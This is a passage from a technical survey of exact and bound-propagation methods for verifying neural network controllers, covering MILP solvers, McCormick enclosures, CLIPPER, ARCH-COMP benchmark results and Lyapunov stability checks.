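Dutta and colleagues' tool Sherlock combines gradient search with integer programming to find the highest and lowest output of a network. To find the highest, it starts from a random input, identifies the on-off pattern there, and solves a linear program for the best input with that pattern. It repeats this until the output stops improving, at some value $v$. A MILP then checks whether any input gives an output of at least $v+\delta$, where $\delta$ is a tolerance of 0.001. If so, the gradient search restarts from that input. If not, $v+\delta$ is a proven upper bound. Each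 restart raises the output by at least $\delta$, so the process must end.

In the running example, a gradient search from $x=0.9$ ends at $x=1$ with $x^+=0.5$, the local optimum where the solvers described earlier got stuck. The MILP solver then searches for a state with $x^+\ge 0.501$. All such states lie on the spike, between 0.7015 and 0.7186. From the state it returns, the next linear program leads to $x=0.71$. A final check finds no state with $x^+\ge 1.356$, which completes the proof. The local search finds high values with little computation, and the solver only has to find a way out of each local optimum.

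Dutta and colleagues trained a controller with 300 neurons in one layer and 200 in the next to imitate a slower controller for a plant with three state variables. They used Sherlock to prove that the command stays between −2.68772 and 3.00263 when each variable is between −0.5 and 0.5. Bounds like these could show that a command never exceeds what a motor can deliver, but they are only an open-loop result.

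In other tests, Sherlock handled a two-input network with 1,500 neurons in under 10 minutes. Reluplex, an early verifier for ReLU networks, failed to finish within an hour on four of the six networks in that test. Networks of the same size could differ greatly in difficulty. On random networks with ten inputs and 250 neurons, Sherlock solved 99 of 100 cases within 20 minutes when 5% of the weights were nonzero, but none when half were.

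### How solvers compare

A verifier that returns only yes or no can still find a maximum by bisection. The user asks whether the output can exceed some value, then halves the remaining interval after each answer. Narrowing an interval of width 1 to 0.0001 takes 14 calls, and each call repeats much of the previous one's work. *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (Strong, Wu and colleagues, 2020) avoids this repetition by building the optimisation into the verifier Marabou, a successor to Reluplex. The resulting version, MarabouOpt, solves a linear program at each node of a search tree and discards any branch whose bound is below the best value found.

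They compared it with bisection (MarabouBin) and with MIPVerify, which tightens the bounds and then passes the whole network to a MILP solver. The 785 test problems came from three sources:

- 45 ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. Some problems asked how strongly a network can prefer a wrong command, and others asked for the smallest change to one input that produces a wrong command.
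- Networks that estimate an aircraft's distance from the centre line of a taxiway from a 16-by-8-pixel image. The problem was to find the largest estimate for images close to a given one.
- Networks that recognise handwritten digits, where the problem was to find the smallest change to an image that causes a mistake.

Each solver had one processor and two hours per problem. The table shows how many problems it solved.

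| Solver | ACAS Xu, wrong command (180) | ACAS Xu, smallest change (225) | Taxiway (180) | Digits (200) | Total (785) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify | 90 | 138 | 180 | 61 | 469 |
| MarabouOpt | 97 | 174 | 126 | 14 | 411 |
| MarabouBin | 82 | 123 | 120 | 29 | 354 |

MarabouOpt did better on the collision-avoidance networks and MIPVerify did better on the image networks, so neither is better overall. Together they solved 519 of the 522 problems that at least one of the three solvers could solve. A third of all the problems remained unsolved by any solver, even though these are all open-loop problems.

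Strong and colleagues also measured how close gradient methods come to the true maximum. The three methods typically took less than half a second. L-BFGS, which also estimates curvature, came closest, and its answers were often near the exact ones. But some gaps were large. The comparison covers only problems that an exact solver could finish, so it doesn't show how well the gradient methods do on the hardest ones.

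### The smallest sensor error that causes a failure

In *Provable observation noise robustness for neural network control systems*, Krish, Mata and colleagues (2024) look for the smallest sensor errors that lead to a failure. They search over whole sequences of errors, because later commands can correct a single wrong one, and they measure each sequence by its largest error.

This method works for controllers that choose from a short list of commands. A sensor error affects the aircraft's path only if it changes the command, so the starting state and the sequence of commands determine the whole trajectory. For each state and possible command, the method uses bisection with the network verifier nnenum to find the smallest error that makes the network choose that command. The search builds a tree of possible trajectories and always extends the one with the smallest error so far. The first trajectory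 to reach a failure therefore has the smallest possible error, to within the bisection's tolerance of 0.01% of each sensor's range.

The proof covers one starting state. To search over many, Krish and colleagues use Bayesian optimisation. For ACAS Xu, they start from a collision and run the motion backwards to a point where the aircraft was still safe. The smallest error they found was 0.63% of the sensor range. Bayesian optimisation got close to this after about 110 tree searches, while random sampling took more than 200. Bayesian optimisation often settled on 0.65%, because the true minimum lies where the values jump and the method fits a smooth surface to them. The outer search therefore gives only an upper bound on the error the system can tolerate.

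Comparison with the exact result also shows that weaker attacks can overstate a controller's robustness. For a controller that balances a pole on a cart, with trajectories of up to 15 steps, the proven minimum disturbance for a successful attack was 1.6% in the cases tested. An attack that trains a second network as the adversary first succeeded at 1.65% but needed 2.5% to succeed every time. Two simpler attacks, which choose when to disturb the controller, needed at least 13.2% and 14.7%. Relying on either of these would have overstated the controller's robustness by a factor of more than eight.

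The tree can grow very quickly. In one test system, an aircraft joining a formation, each state had up to 16 successors. The system's original controller gave continuous commands. When Krish and colleagues replayed the harmful errors on that controller, the aircraft came closer together but did not collide.

### Measuring a network against the controller it imitates

For a network that imitates a model predictive controller (MPC), there is another way to use an exact solver. If the MPC is known to be safe, the question is how far the network's action can differ from the MPC's. Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, compute the largest difference over all allowed states:

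$$\gamma=\max_{x}\ \|u_{MPC}(x)-u_{network}(x)\|.$$

The difficulty is that the MPC's action is itself the answer to an optimisation problem. With a linear plant, linear limits and a quadratic cost, that problem is convex, so the KKT conditions identify its solution exactly. All of these conditions are linear except the rule that each multiplier times the slack in its constraint must be zero. One binary variable $\beta$ per constraint handles this rule:

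$$0\le\mu\le M\beta,\qquad 0\le \text{slack}\le M(1-\beta).$$

Either the multiplier or the slack is then zero. Combining these conditions with the network's encoding makes the search for $\gamma$ a single MILP.

Stability follows if the MPC can tolerate the network's error. *Tube MPC* plans with tightened limits so that the real state can stray from the plan without breaking the original limits. Suppose it tolerates disturbances of up to $\hat\gamma$ in its action. The network's action is the MPC's action plus an error of at most $\gamma$, so if $\gamma\le\hat\gamma$, the network keeps the system within its limits and brings it close to the target. A constant error bound cannot guarantee that the system settles exactly on the target, so a simple linear controller takes over near it.

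Schwan and colleagues tested this on a DC-DC converter, a circuit that changes one voltage into another. Its linear model has two state variables, current and voltage, and one control, the fraction of time a switch is on. They trained a network with two layers of 50 neurons on 5,000 examples from a tube MPC that tolerates an error of 0.1. The network's largest error was 0.073, which is within this tolerance and so proves that the network is safe wherever the tube MPC has a solution.

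Schwan and colleagues also approximated an ordinary MPC, using a network that contains a small optimisation problem as one of its layers. The largest error was 0.24, about a quarter of the control's range, at zero current and a voltage of 6.79. This MPC has no built-in tolerance for error, so stability can't be inferred from the largest error alone. They proved stability near the target by solving a harder mixed-integer problem with a quadratic objective. On a cheap microcontroller, the network took at most 27.5 microseconds per decision, fast enough to run 10,000 times a second.

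Compared with the covering argument of Alsmeier and colleagues, this approach needs far fewer examples and no estimated Lipschitz constant. But it applies only to MPCs that a MILP can represent exactly, whereas theirs handles nonlinear plants. The MILP's solving time grows exponentially with the number of layers and neurons per layer. It also increases with the MPC horizon, since each additional constraint adds a binary variable.

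### Four steps of the closed loop

Sosnin and Tsay (2024), in *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, measured the benefit of tighter bounds over several steps. Their plant is linear, with four state variables and two controls. They trained 100 networks with six layers of 10 neurons to imitate an MPC. For each network, they computed how far the state can move in a randomly chosen direction after four steps, with a time limit of one hour. Each problem contains one copy of the 60-neuron network per step, for a total of 240 ReLUs.

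In the table, the relaxation gap is the difference between the first linear program's bound and the true optimum, as a percentage. The solving times are averages over the networks that every method solved. The "tighter encoding" splits each neuron's weighted input sum into four parts, which improves the relaxation but adds variables.

| Source of bounds | Relaxation gap | Time to compute bounds (s) | Solving time (s) | Solved (of 100) |
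|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 2,217,424% | 0.03 | 996 | 76 |
| CROWN | 463,992% | 1.4 | 933 | 73 |
| α-CROWN | 8,302% | 65 | 572 | 82 |
| Linear programs | 5,016% | 9.4 | 423 | 86 |
| Linear programs, tighter encoding | 3,134% | 85 | 272 | 96 |
| MILPs | 40% | 1,126 | 5.7 | 100 |

A good controller pulls the state back towards its target, so the true range of states should shrink with each step. Only the exact bounds from MILPs shrank. The range computed by every other method grew exponentially, though much more slowly with the tighter methods.

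Exact bounds cut the solving time from 996 seconds to 5.7 seconds, but computing them took 1,126 seconds. For a single direction, the linear programs with the tighter encoding were fastest overall, at about 357 seconds. But the exact bounds can be reused for every direction, and describing a set of states requires several directions. At these average times, exact bounds take less total time for four or more directions.

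The problem was harder for deeper networks. With all 60 neurons in a single layer, every method solved all 100 cases, and even with interval bounds, solving took only 63 seconds. Tighter bounds helped less when Sosnin and Tsay computed the largest error against the MPC. For the six-layer networks, exact bounds raised the number of solved cases from 67 to 73. Sosnin and Tsay suggest that most of the difficulty in this calculation comes from encoding the MPC, which tighter bounds on the network do not simplify.

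These experiments are still far from the size of the cruise-control problem, which has about 20 times as many ReLUs as the four-step test.

### Newer approaches

The timings from 2017 and 2020 are out of date. Marabou gained a tighter bounding method after Strong and colleagues ran their tests, and for large networks, newer tools compute bounds on graphics processors instead of using a general-purpose solver. The encoding is still in use, and *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (2025) presents MILP as a way to verify ReLU controllers with a globally optimal answer.

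For stability, the main alternative is *semidefinite programming*, a form of convex optimisation over matrices. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) describes methods that replace each network with quadratic constraints on its inputs and outputs, and search for a stability proof that holds for all behaviour those constraints allow. This avoids branching, but the constraints also allow behaviour the network never shows, so the search can fail even when the controller is stable.

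Some researchers now choose an error bound before training a network to imitate an MPC, instead of measuring the error afterwards. *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025) designs the training to meet this bound, which makes a later check unnecessary if the paper's assumptions hold. Alsmeier and colleagues do the same for nonlinear plants.

Exact methods have made less progress on nonlinear plants. For linear plants, *explicit MPC* precomputes the controller's action as a piecewise linear function, and a MILP can compute the largest error between the network and this function, as well as the Lipschitz constant of that error. For nonlinear dynamics, *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) names two open problems, which are efficiently correcting a network's predictions so that they satisfy the constraints exactly and certifying that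 the resulting closed loop is stable.

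## Branch and bound over the controller and nonlinear dynamics together

Fixing every ReLU on or off makes a network linear, but the plant it controls may still be nonlinear. In the ARCH-COMP unicycle benchmark, a small wheeled vehicle moves at a rate of $v\cos\theta$ in one direction and $v\sin\theta$ in the other, where $v$ is its speed and $\theta$ its heading. A mixed-integer linear program cannot exactly represent a sine or a product of two continuous variables. Exact methods for such plants therefore enclose each nonlinear term between linear upper and lower bounds, then split the range of states into smaller pieces, where the bounds are tighter.

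### Bounding a product

Suppose $x$ lies between $l_x$ and $u_x$, and $y$ between $l_y$ and $u_y$. Neither $x-l_x$ nor $y-l_y$ can be negative, so their product cannot be negative either. Multiplying out $(x-l_x)(y-l_y)\ge 0$ gives a lower bound on $xy$. The same argument with the distances to the other limits gives three more bounds:

$$
\begin{aligned}
xy &\ge \max\{\,l_x y + l_y x - l_x l_y,\;\; u_x y + u_y x - u_x u_y\,\},\\
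xy &\le \min\{\,u_x y + l_y x - l_y u_x,\;\; l_x y + u_y x - u_y l_x\,\}.
\end{aligned}
$$

These are the *McCormick bounds*. A linear program can use them by adding a new variable for $xy$.

For a speed between 1 and 3 and a cosine between 0 and 1, the midpoint is a speed of 2 and a cosine of 0.5. The true product there is 1, both lower bounds are 0.5 and both upper bounds are 1.5. The error is largest at this point and equals a quarter of the product of the two widths, $2\times1/4=0.5$. Splitting the speed range at 2 halves the largest error to 0.25, and splitting the cosine range in half as well reduces it to 0.125.

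A square is a variable times itself, so the same bounds cover the cruise controller's drag term. For speeds between 22 and 33, the largest error in $v^2$ is $11^2/4$, or about 30. Multiplying by the drag coefficient of 0.0001 reduces this to 0.003, which hardly matters. Errors in the unicycle's products matter much more, because those products directly determine where the vehicle goes.

### Splitting the range

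*Spatial branch and bound* splits the range of a continuous variable instead of fixing a neuron. It halves any part of the range that its bounds cannot rule out, then recomputes the straight-line bounds on each half. General-purpose global solvers for nonconvex problems work this way. Splitting on neurons eventually ends because the network is linear once every neuron is fixed. A spatial search usually stops when the optimality gap falls below a tolerance, because McCormick bounds keep some error however small the part is.

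The running example shows how this works even though its plant is linear. We halve the range of initial states, recompute each ReLU's straight-line bounds, and keep halving the part that contains the spike's peak.

| Part containing the peak | Upper bound on $x^+$ | Value at its midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 41.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 24.7 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 7.08 | 0.313 |
| 0.625 to 0.75 | 5.80 | 0.344 |
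| 0.6875 to 0.75 | 3.24 | 0.484 |
| 0.6875 to 0.71875 | 1.71 | 0.664 |
| 0.703125 to 0.71875 | 1.355 | 1.262 |

Each discarded half has an upper bound below 0.67, so it is safe. After 13 parts, the bound equals the true maximum, 1.355, and the last midpoint is a counterexample. Splitting on the middle neuron took only three linear programs, because it cut the range where the network bends. Halving does not use the network's structure, but it also works when the plant is curved.

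Suppose the plant were $x^+=x+xu$. Over the whole range, the control $u$ lies between −0.5 and 0.645, so the McCormick bounds on $xu$ can be wrong by up to 0.286. On the last part in the table, they are wrong by at most 0.0034. A linear program then bounds $x^+$ to within 0.004 of its true maximum of 1.168. The same splits tighten the bounds on both the ReLUs and the product.

### Enclosing a curve in advance

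*OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) instead chooses the pieces before the search starts. It first rewrites the plant as a series of simple steps. For example, $\sin(x^2+y-\log z)$ becomes a square, a logarithm, a sum and a sine, each with its own variable. It then encloses each curved step between upper and lower piecewise-linear bounds.

For a curve that bends upwards, such as $z^2$, the upper line consists of *secants*, which join points on the curve, and the lower line consists of *tangents*, which touch the curve from below. The algorithm places the breakpoints to minimise the area between the lines and the curve. Between 0 and 1, a single secant overestimates $z^2$ by up to 1/4, and secants over $m$ equal intervals overestimate it by up to $1/(4m^2)$. For a curve that bends downwards, the tangents lie above and the secants below. A function like sine bends both ways, so the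 algorithm splits it where the bending changes direction.

OVERT shifts both variables in a product so that they are positive, then rewrites the product as $xy=\exp(\log x+\log y)$. This replaces one product with three curved functions, each needing its own enclosure. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025) introduces a later algorithm, OvertPoly, which combines one-variable bounds into an enclosure for a function of several variables. OvertPoly stores a lower and an upper value at each point of a grid and interpolates linearly between neighbouring grid points.

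Both tools pass the enclosures and the network to a mixed-integer solver. Some binary variables select the pieces of each curve, and others switch the ReLUs. Adding pieces tightens the enclosure but enlarges the problem, and the pieces cover the whole range, including regions that turn out not to matter.

An enclosure allows some behaviour that the real plant cannot produce, so the solver may return a *spurious counterexample*, one that does not occur when replayed on the real plant. However, if the enclosure contains no counterexample, the discrete-time plant has none either. A model fitted to simulations, such as FReaK's, cannot give this guarantee.

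### Bound propagation on a graphics processor

A mixed-integer solver spends most of its time on linear programs. The verifier α,β-CROWN replaces them with a much cheaper calculation, which Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. It represents a function as a graph of elementary operations, and needs only a pair of straight-line bounds for each operation. To find a lower bound on the output over a box of inputs, it works backwards:

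1. Start with the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons.
2. Replace each neuron that has a positive weight with its lower line, and each neuron that has a negative weight with its upper line.
3. Substitute the previous layer's formula and repeat until only the inputs remain.
4. The result is a linear function $a^\top x+b$. Its minimum over the box takes the lower limit of every input with a positive coefficient and the upper limit of every input with a negative one.

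Swapping the lines and the limits gives an upper bound. Each neuron's lines depend on the range of its input, which the tool finds by running the same procedure starting from that neuron.

The procedure resembles the backward pass that computes a gradient, and takes about as long. Li and colleagues report that it supports products, division, sines, square roots and the common activation functions, so the same computation graph can contain both the plant and the network.

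Graphics processors are fast at applying the same operations to many sets of numbers at once. Bound propagation suits them because every box needs the same matrix multiplications, and Li and colleagues report processing tens of thousands of boxes at a time. Linear programs are harder to solve this way because the number of steps varies and each step depends on the one before. Bound propagation often gives a looser bound on each box than a linear program would, but the tool can process far more boxes in the same time.

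When a box is inconclusive, the tool splits it in two. It can cut the longest side, or the side whose width times its coefficient in the linear bound is largest. If the bound is $2x+0.1y$, and $x$ has width 1 and $y$ has width 5, the tool cuts $x$ under the second rule, since 2 is more than 0.5. Splitting on a neuron adds a constraint that plain bound propagation cannot carry through the network, because it treats each neuron separately. The β-CROWN extension handles this by adding a multiplier for each such constraint, much like the multipliers in the KKT conditions.

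The tool can also minimise a function directly. The cost of a whole trajectory is a function of the inputs at every step, so the tool can search over those inputs and report a proven optimality gap.

### Why the reachable set swells

Many tools compute the range of states after one step, then use it as the starting range for the next. This keeps each calculation small but discards information about which values occur together.

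Without the spike, the running example's controller is $u=-0.5x$, so $x^+=x+u=0.5x$. If $x$ lies between 0 and 1, then $u$ lies between −0.5 and 0. Adding these ranges as if $x$ and $u$ were independent puts $x^+$ between −0.5 and 1, but the true range is 0 to 0.5. The computed range grows by a factor of 1.5 at each step, while the true range halves. After ten steps, the computed range is about 58 wide and the true range is about 0.001 wide.

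Even with the correct control, a box loses the relations between state variables. Suppose each step rotates a square set of states by 45 degrees. The smallest upright box around the rotated square is 1.41 times as wide as the original. If the tool rotates that box and draws a new upright box around it at each step, the box is 16 times as wide after eight steps, although the true set is back where it started. Researchers call this the *wrapping effect*.

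One remedy is to use more flexible shapes than boxes. The tool CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, whose sides can tilt and curve. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach use Taylor models, which are polynomials with an added error interval.

The other remedy is to keep formulas in terms of the initial state. In the example without the spike, this gives $x_1=0.5x_0$, then $x_2=0.25x_0$, and the range shrinks as it should. Sidrane and colleagues describe such calculations as *symbolic* and those that keep only a range as *concrete*. A symbolic calculation has to handle several steps at once, so it takes more computation as the horizon grows.

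### CLIPPER

*Closing the Loop*, by Akinwande and colleagues, introduces CLIPPER, a tool that combines these ideas. CLIPPER represents the whole closed loop as one graph. The inputs are the initial state and the disturbance at each step, and each step has its own copy of the network and of the plant's nonlinear terms. A linear layer adds the current state, the plant's rate of change, the control and the disturbance to give the next state. Bound propagation can therefore run from the last step back to the first without forming a box around the states in between.

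The curved terms start as OvertPoly's grid enclosures. Bound propagation needs a single linear function on each side, so CLIPPER replaces each broken surface with a flat one. It can choose any slope $a$ for the lower side, and then sets the height to

$$b=\min_p\,\big(L(p)-a\cdot p\big),$$

where $p$ runs over the grid points and $L(p)$ is the stored lower value. This puts the flat surface below the stored value at every grid point, so the bound is valid for any slope. CLIPPER adjusts the slopes in 50 gradient steps to tighten it.

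The function $z^2$ has upper values of 0, 0.25 and 1 at the grid points 0, 0.5 and 1. The upper line $z$, with slope 1, is 0.25 too high at the middle grid point. Splitting the range at 0.5 allows a line with slope 0.5 on the left and one with slope 1.5 on the right, both exact at the grid points.

When a subproblem yields neither a proof nor a counterexample, CLIPPER makes one of two kinds of split:

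- An *enclosure refinement* cuts the range of one state variable at one time step. This tightens every curved term that uses the variable, and also narrows the network's input at that step. The cut can be at any step, not only at the initial state. If it does not fall on a grid line, CLIPPER moves it outwards to one, so the two halves may overlap.
- A *neuron split* cuts the range of one neuron's input. For a ReLU, a cut at zero fixes the neuron on or off.

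To choose between splitting a state variable and splitting a neuron, CLIPPER runs a backward pass that measures how sensitive the bound is to each one. It splits the one with the greatest effect on the bound, near the middle of its range. Both kinds of split are scored on the same scale, so the search can focus on whichever contributes most to the looseness of the bound.

For reachability problems, CLIPPER first computes a box for each step. It uses the slower symbolic calculation only where those boxes fail to prove the requirement.

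### CLIPPER's results

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 instances from nine of the benchmarks in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025), after converting them to discrete time. The table gives times in seconds on a workstation with a consumer graphics card. A question mark means the result was inconclusive, and a dash means the tool does not support the instance. An asterisk marks four instances whose requirement is false in discrete time. For those, the table gives the time taken to compute the reachable set, not to find a counterexample.

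| Instance | State variables | CLIPPER | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify | immrax | CROWN-Reach | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 0.5 | 12.0 | 111 | 10.0 | ? | 60.4 |
| TORA, ReLU | 4 | 0.7 | 562 | 984 | 6.1 | ? | 2.0 |
| TORA, sigmoid\* | 4 | 0.3 | – | – | 12.7 | 0.8 | 17.3 |
| TORA, tanh\* | 4 | 0.1 | – | – | 8.1 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 79.1 | 3,941 | 16,348 | ? | ? | 13.3 |
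| Single pendulum\* | 2 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Airplane\* | 12 | 14.6 | – | – | 61.1 | ? | ? |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3.5 | – | – | 20.0 | 2.4 | ? |
| Quadrotor | 12 | ? | – | – | ? | ? | ? |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | ? | – | – | ? | ? | ? |
| Navigation, standard | 4 | 865 | – | – | ? | ? | 265 |
| Navigation, robust | 4 | 106 | – | – | ? | ? | 7.4 |

TORA is a cart on a spring, steadied by a rotating weight. OVERTVerify is the verification tool built on OVERT.

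CLIPPER solved 10 of the 12 instances and CORA solved eight. But these counts include the four false requirements, where a tool gets credit for computing a reachable set. Of the eight requirements that hold, CLIPPER certified six and CORA five, so CLIPPER leads by one instance, attitude control. No tool solved the quadrotor or docking problem.

CLIPPER's advantage over the two integer-programming tools is much clearer, since they work with similar enclosures. On the unicycle, CLIPPER was about 50 times as fast as OvertPoly and 200 times as fast as OVERTVerify. The older tools also need ReLU controllers, which is why they do not support most of the instances they exclude.

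CORA was faster than CLIPPER on the unicycle and both navigation instances. Akinwande and colleagues think this is because the set of states rotates as the vehicle turns. CLIPPER stores its reachable sets as axis-aligned boxes, so it is subject to the wrapping effect and has to split more often to compensate.

The results for CROWN-Reach are a weaker guide to that tool's usual performance, because it has no discrete-time mode and Akinwande and colleagues changed its source code to replace its method for following the plant between control steps. The modified version certified one of the eight true requirements. In the 2026 competition, which used the original continuous-time plants, CROWN-Reach and CORA each certified seven of the eight, including the quadrotor.

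CLIPPER did not split on a neuron in any of the 12 instances. On the unicycle, only seven of the network's 500 neurons could switch in the initial calculation, and most of the looseness came from the plant. Better enclosures of the dynamics would therefore help on these benchmarks, but faster handling of ReLUs would make little difference.

In a further experiment with 96 subproblems, splitting at any time step gave a final reachable set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the initial states, and took 15% to 25% longer. The flat enclosures are looser but faster to compute. In a second experiment, on the unicycle at step 15, breaking each product into elementary operations instead gave a set 3.3 times smaller but took seven times as long.

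The emergency braking system, in which a generative network replaces the camera, has a much larger controller. Earlier work had divided its states into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 undecided. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these, or 29%. One of its three methods checked whether the car would stop in time even with the weakest braking the controller can command, without analysing the network. Akinwande and colleagues expect the remaining cells to need neuron splits, which their branching rule never selected here either.

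### The 2026 competition

Sasaki and colleagues ran the four competing tools on the same server. In the table, "safe" means the tool proved the requirement, "fails" means it found a violation, and "?" means the result was inconclusive. Times are in seconds, and a dash means the tool reported no result.

| Instance | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | safe, 3.2 | safe, 2.9 | safe, 0.12 | safe, 0.49 |
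| TORA, ReLU | safe, 9.0 | safe, 2.9 | – | safe, 66 |
| TORA, sigmoid | safe, 4.7 | safe, 7.1 | safe, 0.04 | safe, 0.15 |
| TORA, tanh | safe, 2.4 | safe, 5.9 | safe, 0.04 | safe, 0.12 |
| Unicycle | safe, 8.0 | safe, 10.5 | – | safe, 7.1 |
| Single pendulum | safe, 4.1 | safe, 0.65 | fails, 0.03 | safe, 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, less robust | ?, 5.6 | safe, 67 | – | safe, 825 |
| Double pendulum, more robust | fails, 5.6 | fails, 1.2 | – | fails, 0.39 |
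| Airplane | fails, 6.8 | fails, 6.1 | – | fails, 1.9 |
| Attitude control | safe, 5.2 | safe, 3.2 | unclear, 0.92 | safe, 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | safe, 33 | safe, 3,466 | – | ?, 9.5 |
| Spacecraft docking | ?, 95 | – | – | ?, 7.5 |
| Navigation, standard | safe, 412 | safe, 135 | – | – |
| Navigation, robust | safe, 2.3 | safe, 22 | safe, 33 | safe, 7.6 |
| Cart-pole | safe, 227 (smaller set) | ?, 6.5 | – | – |

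On VerticalCAS, the aircraft-avoidance benchmark, CORA and CROWN-Reach agreed on all eight combinations of initial climb rate and pilot behaviour. Both proved three safe and found violations in the other five, taking less than 0.4 seconds each time.

The differing results for the single pendulum do not contradict each other, because immrax analysed a network that acts continuously. The immrax result for attitude control is unclear, because Sasaki and colleagues list it as a violation in a table but describe it as a proof in the text.

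Splitting the initial states made several of the proofs possible. CROWN-Reach divided them into 1,024 boxes for the quadrotor and 640 for the standard navigation controller. JuliaReach needed 240 for TORA with the ReLU controller. The boxes are independent, so a tool can process them in parallel, but their number grows quickly with the number of variables that need splitting.

Training also affected how hard a controller was to verify. The two navigation controllers have the same architecture and both meet the requirement, but the robust one was trained on sets of possible states instead of single points. CORA verified the robust controller about 180 times as fast as the standard one, and CROWN-Reach needed 25 boxes for it instead of 640.

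Even benchmarks with small networks could be hard to verify. In the cart-pole benchmark, the controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, and each of these 500 rounds of feedback can add to the overestimate. CORA succeeded only after shrinking each of the four initial ranges to 40% of its width, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume. The docking benchmark remained unsolved for another year. Its plant is linear, but the formula relating the permitted speed to the distance from the other spacecraft contains square roots.

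The tools proved or refuted essentially the same instances as in 2025. The main change was in speed. JuliaReach's time for the less robust double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14.

### Simulating before attempting a proof

CORA starts with random simulations and attempts a proof only if none of them violates the requirement. An attempt to prove a false requirement can only fail, and may require many splits first, whereas a simulation takes far less computation. On the airplane, JuliaReach set every initial state variable to its highest allowed value and found a violation within seven control steps. It found a violation for the more robust double pendulum controller in the same way in 0.39 seconds, whereas its proof for the less robust controller took almost 14 minutes.

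An ordinary simulation rounds numbers and only approximates continuous motion, so a narrow violation could be a numerical error. To rule this out, CORA and JuliaReach compute a reachable set around the violating trajectory. If that whole set enters the unsafe region, the violation is real in the model. This is much easier than bounding every trajectory from a large initial set, because the reachable set starts as a single point.

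α,β-CROWN first runs a gradient search from many starting points at once. If this finds no violation, the tool tries a single pass of bound propagation over the whole range, and only then starts to split it into smaller boxes. It repeats the search inside these boxes, where a violation may be easier to find. In the running example, the seventh midpoint in the table was the first to reveal the spike. If the tool reaches its time limit with some boxes undecided, it reports an inconclusive result.

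### Polynomial and semidefinite relaxations

Straight lines are not the only way to bound a curved function. A polynomial that can be written as a *sum of squares* (SOS) is never negative. For example, $x^2-x+\tfrac14=(x-\tfrac12)^2$, which proves that $x^2-x$ is at least $-\tfrac14$. If inequalities $g_j(x)\ge 0$ describe the allowed set, a lower bound $\lambda$ on a polynomial $p$ follows from

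$$p(x)-\lambda=\sigma_0(x)+\sum_j\sigma_j(x)\,g_j(x),$$

where every $\sigma_j$ is a sum of squares. Semidefinite programming finds the largest $\lambda$ for a given degree. Raising the degree tightens the bound, which under mild conditions approaches the true minimum. A ReLU also fits this format, because $z=\max(a,0)$ is equivalent to $z\ge0$, $z\ge a$ and $z(z-a)=0$.

The difficulty is the size of the main matrix, which has $\binom{n+k}{k}$ rows for $n$ variables and order $k$, where order $k$ allows polynomials of degree up to $2k$. The cruise controller's 50 later states contain 300 variables, so order 2 would need a matrix with more than 45,000 rows, even without the neurons.

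In *Composition and tensor train structure in polynomial optimization*, Balada Gaggioli, Henrion and Korda (2026) reduce the size of their matrices by using the fact that each state depends only on the previous state and the current input. Each matrix involves only a few neighbouring variables, so its size depends on the number of state variables instead of the length of the chain. For a 20-stage network with three state variables and polynomial activations, they computed upper and lower limits on one variable at every stage. All 50 random trajectories stayed within these limits and came close to them.

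Numerical accuracy becomes a problem on larger problems. On a test polynomial with 1,000 variables and a known minimum of 2, the two methods returned lower bounds of 2.08 and 2.05. A valid lower bound cannot exceed the minimum, so rounding and solver errors had invalidated both. The faster method took 30 seconds and the slower one 36 minutes. Anyone using such a bound as a certificate would have to check the solver's answer separately.

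Other work reduces the size of the problem for particular networks. *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (2026) concerns cases where the order-2 relaxation is exact for a network with one ReLU layer. Wang, Seiler and colleagues address deep networks in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026). Semidefinite certificates for deep networks usually grow with the total number of neurons, but the size of the matrix conditions in this paper depends only on the widths of the last two layers. These conditions apply to the closed loop and bound how far two trajectories can differ relative to the difference in their disturbances. The bound covers all the disturbances without branching, but it does not identify the worst one.

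## Searching for states that break a stability proof

Most of the searches so far cover a fixed horizon. A proof that the cruise controller keeps its distance for 5 seconds doesn't cover the sixth, and a longer horizon has the same limitation after its last step. A stability proof covers all later times, even though the search behind it covers only one time step.

### From a whole trajectory to one step

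The proof relies on a *Lyapunov function* $V$, which assigns a number to each state, much like an energy. Write $g(x)$ for the state that follows $x$ in the closed loop, and let $x^*$ be an *equilibrium*, a state that the closed loop never leaves once it is there. $V$ must meet two conditions:

- $V(x^*)=0$, and $V(x)>0$ at every other state;
- $V(g(x))<V(x)$ at every state except $x^*$.

The second is the *decrease condition*. If $V$ and $g$ are continuous and the trajectory stays in a bounded region where both conditions hold, it must approach the equilibrium. Li and colleagues use a stronger version, $V(g(x))\le(1-\kappa)V(x)$, which also bounds how fast $V$ decreases. With $\kappa=0.1$, $V$ falls to at most about 0.5% of its starting value within 50 steps. In continuous time, the rate of change of $V$ along the trajectory must be negative.

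Checking the decrease condition is a worst-case search:

$$\text{maximise } V(g(x))-V(x)\ \text{ over the states } x \text{ in a region}.$$

If the maximum away from the equilibrium is negative, the condition holds. The optimisation problem includes only one copy of the controller, however long the guarantee lasts. The cruise controller's network would contribute 100 ReLUs instead of 5,000, plus those of $V$ if $V$ is also a network. The difficulty is finding a suitable $V$, for which there is no general method.

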